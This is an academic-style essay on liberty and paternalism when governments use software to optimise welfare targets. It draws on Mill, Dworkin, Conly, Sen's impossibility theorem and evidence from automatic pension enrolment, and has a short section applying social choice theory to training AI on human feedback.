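# Liberty and paternalism under algorithmically optimised public welfare

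## Welfare targets, paternalism and three ideas of freedom

In algorithmically optimised public welfare, governments use software to raise a welfare target, which is a measured quantity that stands for people's good, such as household savings, health, employment or income equality. Governments can also pursue such targets without software, through compulsory pensions, seat-belt laws and tobacco taxes. Software lets them reach more people in smaller steps and revise each step as results come in.

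Many of these steps are small interventions, meaning changes to someone's options, information or incentives that are easy to resist individually. It is harder to say whether a long series of them, chosen by a system that keeps whatever works, can make people less free. The answer depends on what welfare, paternalism and freedom are, and philosophers and economists disagree about all three.

### How a public system optimises welfare

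Suppose a health agency runs the canteens in a country's public buildings, where staff order lunch through an app. The agency makes salad the default, so anyone who does not choose a meal gets a salad. Burgers, chips and cake stay on the menu at the same prices, one tap away.

An agency that wants to optimise welfare this way needs an objective, for instance that its staff live well. It can't measure directly how well someone is living, so it also needs a proxy it can count, such as the share of lunches that contain vegetables or average blood pressure at the yearly check-up. Analysts frequently use quality-adjusted life years, a rough measure of health, as an indicator of welfare in general, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well being*. The levers the agency can adjust are the default, the order of the dishes, the prices and the wording of reminders. The app records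 what people eat after each change, and the software uses this feedback to keep the changes that improved the proxy and drop the others.

Let x be a setting of all the levers and m(x) the resulting average value of the proxy. The software searches for the x with the highest m(x). The search does not use people's actual welfare, w(x). Raising m raises w only to the extent that the two are correlated, and a thorough search can find settings where they diverge. For example, if the proxy is the share of lunches that contain vegetables, a default that puts lettuce on every tray scores very well even if the lettuce is thrown away.

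A planner setting an objective for a whole society needs a rule for comparing outcomes that are better for some people and worse for others. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. It scores each possible state of society, for example by adding up everyone's welfare or by giving extra weight to the worst off, so that the planner can choose the state with the highest score.

### What the target is supposed to stand for

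Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. They usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). On a hedonist theory, well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. On a desire theory, it is getting what one wants. On an objective list theory, some things, such as health, friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

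The agency's theory of welfare changes what its software does. In *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2018) imagines a cafeteria that displays fruit at the front and chocolate cake at the back. One customer, Mortimer, has just lost his job, and today the cake may really be better for him. Suppose an agency's software chose the default meal. A hedonist agency would track people's moods over months or years, including the misery of later illness, and its software might well learn to offer Mortimer cake on bad days. An agency with a desire theory would first have to decide which desires count. If it counts the desires people reveal by ordering, it would keep salad as the default only where most people would have chosen salad anyway. If it counts the desires people would have if they were calm and fully informed, it has to guess what those are. An agency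 that puts health on an objective list can keep serving Mortimer salad and treat his complaint as no evidence that the lunch is bad for him, unless the list also includes making one's own decisions.

Economists long avoided the problem by assuming that choices reveal preferences and that satisfying preferences makes people better off. Hausman points out that these assumptions make paternalism impossible, because interfering with a choice can only do harm. Behavioural economists then showed that choices are unstable. For example, people are more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die.

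One response is to look for people's underlying "true" preferences. Hausman thinks this is hopeless as a basis for policy, and believes that officials in practice rely on a folk theory of well-being, made up of rules of thumb such as that health ordinarily matters more than sweets. Such rules can justify moving the fruit forward for a whole city, but they are too general to determine what Mortimer should have for lunch. Designers of personalised systems hope to close this gap with data about each person, but data about what Mortimer orders don't settle which theory of welfare to apply.

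### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic case against compelling people for their own good. His harm principle allows society to compel an adult only to protect other people, not to benefit the adult's own health or character. The principle restricts the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties, but it allows argument, warning and pleading. Mill exempted children and societies he considered too backward for free discussion. In those societies, he accepted despotism as long as it improved the people under it.

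Mill based his case for liberty on utility, "grounded on the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", rather than on abstract rights, so he had to explain why leaving people alone does more good than correcting them. Part of his answer was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider does, and care more about the result. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which it may misapply even when they are true. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

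Mill also argued that judgment, foresight and self-control, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them only when they make choices. In his view, someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate.

Good data weaken the argument from knowledge, at least for matters like pension arithmetic, where a computer may assess a person's situation more accurately than the person does. If anything, they strengthen the argument from practice, because the better a system's choices are, the less reason people have to practise making their own.

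Mill's arguments in *On Liberty* may not apply to nudging people towards a salad. Hausman reads the book as being about coercion; Mill had little to say about influence that leaves people free to refuse, and the word "paternalism" did not yet exist. In *The authors of our own lives*, the behavioural policy scholar Adam Oliver (2023) finds passages in Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* that could support either side. Mill saw no infringement of liberty where a government offers a means to some end and lets people use other means if they prefer. But he also counted the need to exercise judgment and self-control among the strongest reasons against extending government. Oliver doubts that Mill would have supported a state that uses people's habits to steer them.

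### Rival definitions of paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

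Each condition must be applied with care. The last requires the agency to act only for the staff's good, which is doubtful if it serves salads partly to cut the state's medical bills. Staff who never noticed the new default haven't agreed to it, so the agency acts without their consent even if they haven't objected. Interference is the hardest condition to judge. Dworkin asks whether a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a suicidal husband has limited his liberty at all, and leaves the question open.

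The same doubt applies to nudges. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers people without forbidding options or changing their cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, call their programme libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards their own good while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Much of this is not paternalism by Dworkin's conditions, which require interference with a person's liberty or autonomy. A warning on a cigarette packet, for example, interferes with neither. He suggests that "libertarian benevolence" would be just as good a name.

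In *Future Imperfect*, the economist Julian Le Grand (2018) uses a definition he developed with Bill New. Under this definition, a government intervention is paternalistic towards someone if it is meant to address that person's failure of judgment and to further that person's own good. The definition leaves out interference and consent. The salad default is therefore paternalistic if the agency introduced it because it thinks staff choose lunch badly, however easy the burger is to get. Telling staff what is in the burger is not paternalistic, because they still make the judgment themselves.

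Le Grand separates paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. He argues that a government may correct mistakes people make in pursuing their own aims, because evidence can show that they make them, but may not replace the aims, because those are a matter of values. His test case is Jane, who is 18 and wants a packet of cigarettes. An agency estimates that smoking will reduce her well-being in later life by more than it increases it now. That estimate alone does not justify overruling her, since she knows smoking is risky and has presumably taken that into account. If she has misjudged the size of the risk, the agency should inform her. If she gives the future less weight, the agency has no grounds to call her preference mistaken.

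The remaining ground for paternalism is a defect in reasoning. Le Grand and New list four such defects: limited technical ability, limited willpower, limited objectivity, and limited experience or imagination. At 18, Jane can hardly imagine being 65 and ill from smoking, so she misjudges how bad it would be even when she knows the odds. Le Grand would therefore make it harder for her to smoke, preferably through a tax or a smoking permit, which damage her autonomy less than a ban.

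Oliver replies that outsiders cannot tell such failures from unusual tastes. Some people who save little for old age may foresee it clearly and still prefer to live in the moment. This is a strong objection to automated systems, because a record of low savings looks the same whether the saver was careless or content.

Hausman offers a third definition, building on the work of the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Under this definition, a policy is paternalistic if it aims to replace a decision that properly belongs to a person with the policy-maker's own, for that person's benefit. This covers measures that Dworkin's first condition might miss. Hausman's example is a cut in unemployment insurance that its supporters defend as good for the unemployed, on the grounds that the payments discourage them from working.

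### Two meanings of "soft"

Philosophers and economists both distinguish hard from soft paternalism, but they draw the line differently. For philosophers, it depends on whether the person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a broken bridge and nobody can warn him in time. A soft paternalist will seize him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist will sometimes hold him back even if he knows. In behavioural economics and public policy, the line depends on the method. As Oliver uses the terms, hard paternalists ban things and soft paternalists rearrange the setting in which people choose.

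An intervention can be soft in one sense and hard in the other. Grabbing a stranger on a bridge is soft in the philosophers' sense, but its method is hard because it uses force. Making salad the default for people who are well informed about chips and still want them is soft in method, but it works against an informed preference. When officials call a programme "soft", they are usually describing its method, not whether it respects what people knowingly want.

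### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism. She would have the state ban cigarettes and trans fats, cut restaurant portions, raise compulsory savings and limit how much debt people can run up. She starts from a case few would dispute, in which someone beside you is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. You tell him, he does not believe you, and you pull his arm away. Conly holds that people often harm themselves badly in ordinary life through similar errors in thinking. The case for respecting autonomy was based on the assumption that adults reason well about their own lives, but psychologists have shown that they often do not, and telling them so rarely helps. After decades of health education and heavy tobacco taxes, about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, and she thought most of them wished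 they did not.

Conly objects that nudges manipulate people, and so fail to treat them as rational, yet still let them ruin their health. She rejects objective theories of welfare and wants laws to help people reach goals they already have rather than impose an ideal life. If someone wants to spend his money collecting licence plates, she would let him, though she finds the wish incomprehensible. She also insists on elected government, since weaknesses that everyone shares don't entitle any group to rule the rest.

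Conly sets four criteria for a coercive measure. It must target an activity that really runs against people's own long-term ends, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden of being told what to do, and it must be the most efficient way of getting the result. Her model is New York City's ban on trans fats in restaurants, which began in 2008. The city had first tried a year of education and voluntary change, but overall use did not fall. Under the ban, the share of restaurants using trans fats dropped from half to less than 2 per cent, and Conly reports no loss of taste and no rise in price.

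She replies to Mill's argument from practice that people left alone tend to conform and to persist in their mistakes, and that they learn to choose well partly by making good choices under guidance. She adds that not having to decide about food additives frees them for decisions they care about.

This is a serious case, and the trans fats example supports it well, though Conly says the example is one of the easiest because nobody has a taste for trans fats as such. Tobacco is harder because, as Hausman allows, some people find the cigar after dinner worth a shorter life, and a ban makes them worse off by their own standards. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) says that nudges often have the advantage where people differ from one another, that the argument for coercion grows stronger where all or most of them err, and that leaving people alone makes a great deal of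 sense where they differ, know the facts and reason without bias. Sunstein reports in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that opponents of paternalism say officials often lack the knowledge to tell these situations apart, and that private interests may sway them.

Conly judges whether paternalism is acceptable solely by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. Her criteria would work quite well as instructions for an optimising system, which exposes a risk she treats as manageable. She counts resentment and the feeling of being controlled as real drawbacks, but software would include only what its designers chose to measure and leave out any other drawback.

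### Negative liberty, autonomy and non-domination

Negative liberty is the absence of interference by others. In the canteen, it depends on what staff can still eat and how much money or effort they need to get it. The burger is still available at the same price, so staff lose almost no negative liberty, whereas a ban on burgers would clearly reduce it. Many possible designs fall between these two, such as an extra screen, a small surcharge or an order deadline the evening before, and there is no sharp line between inconvenience and interference.

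Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgment and values. Hausman shows how it can shrink even when people's options stay nearly the same. One employer sets up a voluntary pension plan, teaches staff how to compare the alternatives and then requires them to choose. Another sets the defaults so that staff end up saving what the employer considers prudent, which is an attempt to control their choice. The salad default resembles the second employer's plan. It works largely because people do not get round to changing it, and those who eat the salad may never have considered an alternative. Sunstein, however, observes that people sometimes prefer not to choose, and that letting them avoid the choice respects their wishes.

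Hausman concludes that nudges are too weak to threaten autonomy much. He cites a trial in which reminders, social support and financial incentives failed to get patients to take their medication, though he grants that one study proves little. His conclusion applies better to a single nudge that an official designs and leaves in place than to nudges selected by software that tries hundreds of variations and discards the weak ones.

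Freedom as non-domination means not being subject to another's uncontrolled power, even if the other never uses it. If the agency can rewrite menus, prices and defaults overnight without giving reasons or hearing appeals, it dominates its staff even in a year when it changes nothing, and even if they all like salad. If a staff committee can demand the agency's reasons and overturn the default, the staff may still get the same salad, but they have contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision that affects them and have it changed. A parliament that bans burgers after an open vote, and that voters can remove, interferes with lunch far more than the agency does but may dominate people less.

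## Sen's theorem on the conflict between welfare and the right to choose

The canteen agency steers its staff because it thinks they choose lunch badly. But even a planner with no such opinion, who follows people's preferences exactly as they are, can conflict with personal choice. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) and illustrated it with an example about two people and a book.

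### One book and two readers

Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Prude thinks the book is indecent and would prefer that nobody read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself, in disgust, than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get even more pleasure from Prude having to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
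|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Suppose a planner has to rank these outcomes and accepts two principles. Whether a person reads a book is for that person to decide, and if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the planner should rank it higher. The ranking then goes as follows:

1. "No one reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does. He prefers not to read, so "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
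2. "Lewd reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what Lewd does. He prefers to read, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads".
3. Prude and Lewd both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the planner picks, another ranks above it. If Prude reads, the planner has overridden Prude. If no one reads, the planner has overridden Lewd. If Lewd reads, the planner has passed over an outcome they both prefer.

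A second copy would not resolve the conflict. Prude would leave his unread and Lewd would read his, but both would still prefer that only Prude read the book.

### The exact conditions

Sen's theorem covers every rule that turns people's rankings of the possible states of society into a social ranking from which society can always pick a best option. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted preferences: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
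2. Weak Pareto, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states. If a person is decisive over x and y, society ranks x above y whenever that person prefers x, and y above x whenever that person prefers y.

Minimal liberalism is a weak requirement. Sen thought that someone who prefers pink walls to white should have them, even if most of the community would rather see white. A liberal would normally want everybody to have many choices of this kind, but the theorem assumes only that two people have one each.

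The general proof uses four different states, w, x, y and z. Ann is decisive over x and y, and Bob over z and w. From best to worst, Ann ranks the states w, x, y, z, and Bob ranks them y, z, w, x. Anyone else in the society agrees with Ann. Society must rank x above y because Ann does, and z above w because Bob does. It must also rank y above z and w above x, because everyone does. The social ranking is therefore a circle, with x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. If the two pairs have one state in common, as in the book example, a circle of three states is enough. If Ann and Bob are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

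In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a related theorem, which says that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a few mild conditions unless one person dictates the result. Economists can escape Arrow's theorem by comparing how much different people gain or lose. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains why such comparisons do not resolve the conflict over the book. Lewd's claim to decide what he reads depends on the fact that it is his own life, not on whether he cares more than Prude does. And a preference that everyone shares is unanimous however weakly they hold it.

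### What follows for a planner

A planner's social welfare function might add up how satisfied each person is with the outcome. Prude and Lewd are both more satisfied when Prude reads than when Lewd reads, so "Prude reads" gets the higher total, even if the planner gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. Depending on how strongly the two feel, the planner will choose "Prude reads" or "no one reads". It will never choose "Lewd reads", which is what happens if each man decides for himself.

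A ranking does not record whose life an outcome concerns, so Lewd's wish to read the book and his wish to see Prude read it go into the total in the same way. Collecting more preferences, or measuring them more accurately, would not separate the two, because the planner needs a different kind of information, namely which decisions belong to whom.

The theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences make a conflict unavoidable, not that such a planner will often override personal choices. Those combinations include preferences about other people's private affairs. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read, Prude would not, and neither would mind. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, points out that personal freedom is easy to grant when nobody's choices affect anyone else's welfare, but that real lives are rarely so separate. For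 example, a man's choice to sleep on his back may make him snore and keep his wife awake.

A planner that pursues measured welfare can come into conflict with the right to choose even when nobody cares what other people choose. The legal scholar Daniel Farber contrasts libertarians, who want people to get what they choose, with followers of Pareto, who on his reading want people to get what they should have chosen for their own welfare. Suppose a woman in the canteen orders a burger, the agency's data show that salad would be better for her, and her lunch makes no difference to anyone else. Under a rule that favours any change that helps someone and hurts no one, she should get the salad, but her right to choose entitles her to the burger. The planner then faces the paternalist's problem of whether to override her choice for her own good. This kind of conflict seems much more common than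 one that depends on a shared wish to make Prude read.

Some defenders of welfare treat Sen's theorem as an argument against rights. If Lewd reads, both men consider the outcome worse than another available one, so it is fair to ask whom the right helps. Farber reports that the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended Sen's result to any moral value other than welfare, including fairness. Anyone who gives such a value independent weight must sometimes accept rules that leave everybody worse off. Most replies to Sen try to avoid choosing between rights and welfare.

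### Ignoring meddlesome preferences

The planner could count only what people want for themselves. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd gets it. Mill would probably have agreed. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, reads him as distinguishing damage to people's interests from the mere frustration of their preferences. On this reading, Lewd may read the book even if everyone else disapproves, as long as it doesn't damage their interests. Green also proves that if people's preferences depend on interests in a sufficiently regular way, Mill's principle and the Pareto principle permit the same changes.

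This is hard to put into practice because rankings don't include people's reasons. A mother who wants her grown son to stop smoking has a preference about his private life, and so does a neighbour who dislikes his religion. The planner must either investigate their motives or list private matters in advance. Either way, it has to go beyond people's rankings, which was Sen's point.

The economists Hillinger and Lapham proposed the opposite solution, which kept all the preferences and dropped the presumption of freedom wherever one person's choice affects another's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this kind of liberalism was an "empty box". It would defend people's freedom to read a book or express a view only when nobody objected, but people need that protection most when others do object.

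### Rights that come before the ranking

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that rights have no place in a social ranking. "The exercise of these rights fixes some features of the world," he wrote, in a passage that Mezzetti quotes, and society then chooses among the outcomes that remain. Lewd's decision to read rules out "no one reads", and Prude's decision not to read rules out "Prude reads", so the planner has only one outcome left and nothing to rank.

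Nozick's order removes the circle, but both men still prefer another outcome to the one it produces. Nozick can accept this because, on his view, unanimous preferences count only among the outcomes that rights leave open.

A harder problem is his assumption that people can all exercise their rights together. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, argue that if rights have to be compatible in this way, people have almost none. Two people can't both exercise a right to read the only copy of a book at the same time. Ownership rules would settle who gets it, but someone has to choose those rules. A state that puts rights first still has to decide which rights people have, and arguments about welfare can again influence that choice.

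### Rights that people can trade

The philosopher Allan Gibbard let people waive their rights. Prude has a right not to read the book. If he exercises that right, Lewd will read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. He does better to waive his right and read the book himself. The planner can then rank "Prude reads" first without the ranking going in a circle. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, notes that Gibbard's version of the liberal principle is consistent with both the Pareto principle and unrestricted preferences.

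Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who questions Sen's example because, if Prude and Lewd both agree to this bargain, the outcome is not obviously illiberal.

A planner that works out the bargain from their preferences is in a weaker position, because it has not asked Prude, who may want to keep his right to refuse even when using it leaves him worse off. The bargain is also difficult to enforce, because once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude has good reason to stop after the first page. Somebody would have to watch him read.

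### Rights as permitted moves

Other critics think Sen misdescribed rights. *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, gives a counterexample, which Pattanaik and Xu (2006) explain in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants their shirts to match and the second wants them to differ. They dress at the same time, know nothing of each other's tastes, and each choose a shirt that avoids the outcome they like least. With some such preferences, both put on white.

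The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the first wore white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in his own shirt, so by Sen's definition society has violated his right. Yet nobody stopped him from wearing blue. The critics therefore define a right as a set of permitted moves, as in a game, together with moves that are forbidden to others. On this account, his right is intact as long as nobody makes a forbidden move, whatever shirts the two people end up wearing.

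If the same two people, with the same preferences, each gamble on their favourite outcome instead of playing safe, the first wears white and the second wears blue. Only their attitude to risk has changed. So even a planner that knew people's preferences perfectly could not work out from those preferences what people would do if left alone.

Pattanaik and Xu find a gap in this account as well. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because she is a Muslim. Whether the move is permitted depends on the motive, which a list of moves leaves out.

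Sen accepts part of the criticism. In his Nobel lecture he distinguishes the process aspect of liberty, being in charge of one's own decisions, from the opportunity aspect, being able to get what one would choose in one's private life. He agrees that his theorem dealt only with opportunity and that a full account needs both, but he denies that considering process removes the conflict. When Prude and Lewd each have a copy, neither makes a forbidden move, yet they end up with an outcome that both like less than another. Defining freedom as non-domination doesn't avoid the problem either. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, finds this definition so similar in form to minimal liberalism that a version of the paradox applies.

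Sen's own solution is to make neither principle absolute. How far each should give way depends partly on people's political values, as well as their desires. Lewd may want Prude to read the book but also believe that what Prude reads is none of his business. A planner that records only the desire will count him in favour of something he would vote against. Sen's solution seems the most convincing, but it leaves a planner with much to decide, such as whether to give liberty a weight in its objective or guarantee a minimum level of it.

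### Training AI on human preferences

Developers of AI chatbots face a similar problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats the raters as voters and applies Sen's theorem to them. He concludes that no democratic method of combining their judgments can guarantee respect for the private preferences of more than one rater. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users instead of one model for everybody.

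The conclusion has the same limits as the theorem. It applies only when everyone has to share a single set of answers and raters may hold any preferences, including preferences about what the model tells other people. Separate models would give users more control over their own conversations, but some users would still object to what other people's models said.

### Can welfare alone justify limited government?

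The economist Gilles Saint-Paul doubts that anyone who judges policies by their effect on welfare can protect liberty reliably. Collins (2016) reviews his argument in *Saint-Paul's The Tyranny of Utility*. Behavioural research weakened economists' old argument for freedom, but economists still aim to maximise welfare, so every new finding about human error becomes a possible reason to intervene. Conly's case for banning cigarettes is one example. Opponents of intervention can dispute the evidence each time, but they will sometimes lose. Saint-Paul concludes that limited government needs a system of values that "cannot be utilitarian", meaning that it cannot judge policies solely by the total welfare they produce.

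He wants society to rule out certain interventions, whatever their supposed benefits. The state could still relieve absolute poverty, but it could not restrict freedom for the sake of public health statistics or average happiness. According to Collins, these proposals take up only two pages at the end of the book.

Utilitarians can reply that liberty usually raises welfare. Even if a particular restriction might do good, they can deny officials the power to impose restrictions case by case, because officials make mistakes and people resent being managed. *Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* (2006) answers Sen in a similar way, drawing on Mill. It applies the Pareto principle to society's choice of a code of rights, and people then make their own choices within that code. Lewd could keep his book under such a code, since a general power to assign people books they hate would presumably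 make most of them worse off.

Saint-Paul himself uses this kind of argument. Collins points out that Saint-Paul defends personal responsibility partly by its results, because people who expect society to hold them responsible have more reason to solve their own problems. Saint-Paul also imagines a cardiologist who learns from happiness research that his Lamborghini is a waste of money, and so drops some of his patients to spend more time with his family. This example is also an argument about welfare, since the advice may be right about the car but is bad for the patients.

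Saint-Paul goes too far if he means that utilitarians have no good case for limited government, but he is right that their case is conditional. It depends largely on what officials don't know and can't enforce, and a state that can predict people's mistakes and check their behaviour cheaply is less limited in both ways. In Sen's example the planner knows everyone's preferences perfectly, and those preferences alone give it no reason to let Lewd read.

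## Automatic pension enrolment and the accumulation of small interventions

A state that wants people to save more for old age can make saving the default and let them refuse. Britain did this in 2012, when it began requiring employers to enrol their staff in workplace pensions. According to *Automatic enrolment* (2026), by the research institute IFS, employers must now enrol employees aged between 22 and state pension age who earn at least £10,000 a year. Total contributions must be at least 8 per cent of the employee's earnings between £6,240 and £50,270, and the employer must pay at least 3 per cent.

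Someone who earns £30,000 and ignores every letter about automatic enrolment saves about £1,900 a year in her pension. Her employer pays about £710 of this, and the rest comes from her wages and tax relief. If she opts out, she keeps her own share as pay but loses her employer's.

### Effects on participation and saving

The share of eligible private-sector employees saving in a workplace pension rose from just over 40 per cent in 2012 to 89 per cent in 2024. That rise could reflect other changes, but the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025) also shows a clear jump in participation at earnings of £10,000, the threshold for automatic enrolment. Fewer than 1 per cent of savers stop in any quarter. By 2025, according to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*,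 22.6 million eligible employees were saving, and about 11 to 12 per cent of new savers opted out.

Automatic pension enrolment is as strong an example of libertarian paternalism as any. It helps the many people who mean to save but never get round to it, and those who would rather have the money now can opt out. Conly's compulsory saving would force both groups to save. Thaler adds, in a 2010 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, that some default is unavoidable. His employer, the University of Chicago, gave staff a few weeks each November to choose their benefits, and it had to decide what to do about professors who forgot. It could repeat last year's choice, cancel the benefit or pick a plan at random. Thaler thinks it should choose the default that will probably leave them best off.

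As with the salad default, high participation doesn't prove consent. Opt-outs did not increase significantly as Britain raised the default contribution from 2 to 5 and then 8 per cent, but leaving also became more expensive, because the employer's contribution that people gave up grew from 1 to 3 per cent.

Joining a pension plan is also different from saving more over a lifetime. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Under escalation, an employee's contribution rate rises at regular intervals unless she refuses. The changes applied only to new staff, so they could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year in the job, as early research did, suggests that the policies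 raised saving by an average of 2.6 per cent of income, but the fullest estimate is 0.6 per cent. Enrolment alone added 0.6 per cent, and escalation added another 0.2 per cent where enrolment was already automatic.

One reason for the gap is that people often start saving without automatic enrolment. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that about a quarter of workers hired before automatic enrolment had joined their plan after one month, and about 80 per cent after 20 months. Escalation is also less popular than early studies suggested. Across 21 plans, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase. Finally, many Americans leave a job before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and they cash out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts when they leave.

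Nine firms are a small sample, and the estimate doesn't carry over directly to Britain, where savers usually can't withdraw the money until their late fifties. Automatic enrolment probably adds more to retirement wealth there, but partly because the law lets savers opt out easily at the start and then gives them no choice about the restriction on withdrawals.

### The slippery slope

In *Little Brother Is Watching You* (2009), the economists Rizzo and Whitman accept for the sake of argument that a nudge may do good, but object that adopting it makes harsher policies more likely and that this risk should count against it. *Paternalist Slopes* (2007), also by Whitman and Rizzo, answers the usual reply, that we can do the right thing now and refuse to do the wrong thing later, by pointing out that different people may make the second decision. A minister who introduces an opt-out scheme cannot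 bind a successor who reconsiders it ten years later.

Rizzo and Whitman describe several ways in which one policy can lead to another, starting with the lack of a clear stopping place. Sunstein and Thaler judge freedom of choice by how difficult it is to refuse, and that difficulty can rise gradually from ticking a box to consulting a lawyer to paying a fine. The right amount of saving is just as vague, because economic theory doesn't say how patient a person ought to be. In Britain, the IFS projects that 66 per cent of private-sector employees with the most common type of pension will avoid a large fall in living standards when they retire, but that 91 per cent will reach a basic minimum standard. Whether an official finds that about a third of these savers need another push, or fewer than a tenth, therefore depends on which target the official adopts.

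A first step also makes the next one easier. Once a government has set up a system to collect a $1.00 tax, raising it to $1.25 costs little more to administer. Voters without time to study a proposal may reasonably take similar laws as evidence that it is acceptable, and lobbyists who have won once look more likely to win again.

Sometimes a nudge weakens the efforts people were already making. The psychologists Fishbach and Trope invited students to take a test that could be held at one in the morning, and offered half of them $20. The unpaid students rated the test as more important and agreed to a larger penalty if they cancelled. It seems they were strengthening their own motivation, which the paid students had less need to do. If savers react to official pressure in the same way, the policy will achieve less than its designers hoped, and they may turn to stronger measures. The low American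 estimates have already led Choi and colleagues to suggest that making savings from earlier jobs harder to withdraw could greatly increase the effect of automatic policies. This may well be good advice, but Rizzo and Whitman would also expect it, since the weak effect of a nudge has become a reason for a restriction.

Politicians may also forget the conditions that economists attach to their proposals. The economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues proposed a test for policies that help people who make mistakes at some cost to people who don't. If p is the share of people who make the mistake, B the benefit to each of them and C the cost to each of the others, the policy passes when

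pB − (1 − p)C > 0.

If one person in ten makes the mistake, B has to be more than nine times C. Yet Camerer and his colleagues also wrote that such policies are attractive as long as p is above zero. They gave the correct condition in their next paragraph, but Rizzo and Whitman expect politicians to remember the simpler version.

The reasons for a policy can change too. Governments first banned smoking in public buildings mainly to protect non-smokers. Researchers then found that the bans also made smokers smoke less, and campaigners began to recommend them for that reason. This made it easier to argue for bans on beaches, where non-smokers gain very little.

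Rizzo and Whitman's last group of mechanisms depends on politicians sharing the biases they want to correct in others. In one experiment, people split about equally between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but moved towards the mid-priced one when a more expensive model was added. Policies may work the same way. Requiring employers to enrol staff looks moderate next to compulsory saving. Once enrolment is normal, default escalation becomes the moderate option, then saving without an opt-out, and finally limits on how people invest. Rizzo and Whitman call this part of their article the most tentative, because nobody had tested these biases in this setting.

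### Thaler's reply and the evidence since

Whitman repeated the slippery-slope argument in Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the New Paternalism*. Thaler compared it to a phobia of slopes on flat ground and asked, "But where is the evidence for this slope risk?" He argued that if nudges led to further paternalism, bans should do so even more, yet Prohibition led to no wave of similar laws and Americans later repealed it. He thought Whitman's main example, smoking, was a poor one because most smoking laws protect other people. He also said that opponents can make a slippery-slope argument against anything. When the United States considered ending the draft, for instance, they warned that volunteers would turn the army into a band of mercenaries.

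Thaler is right that a list of mechanisms isn't evidence that they operate, but his own examples are weaker. Prohibition was a ban that people noticed and resented, so its repeal is poor evidence about small steps that people hardly notice. His point about smoking laws holds for the first restrictions on aeroplanes and in offices, but not for later ones that campaigners defended mainly because they made smokers quit.

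Pensions allow a better test, because Rizzo and Whitman set out the steps in advance. In 2009 none of them had happened in the United States. Congress has since taken the first two together. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans, the standard American workplace pension, to enrol staff automatically and raise their contributions over time. Ten states have also passed laws requiring employers without such a plan to enrol their workers in individual retirement accounts. These laws compel employers to do what had been optional, but workers can still opt out. Neither the United States nor Britain has removed that right, which is the step that matters most to libertarian paternalists.

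The order of events does not show that one step caused the next. Congress may have required automatic enrolment simply because it seemed to work, and a successful default can weaken the case for compulsion. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare governments that nudged first with similar governments that did not.

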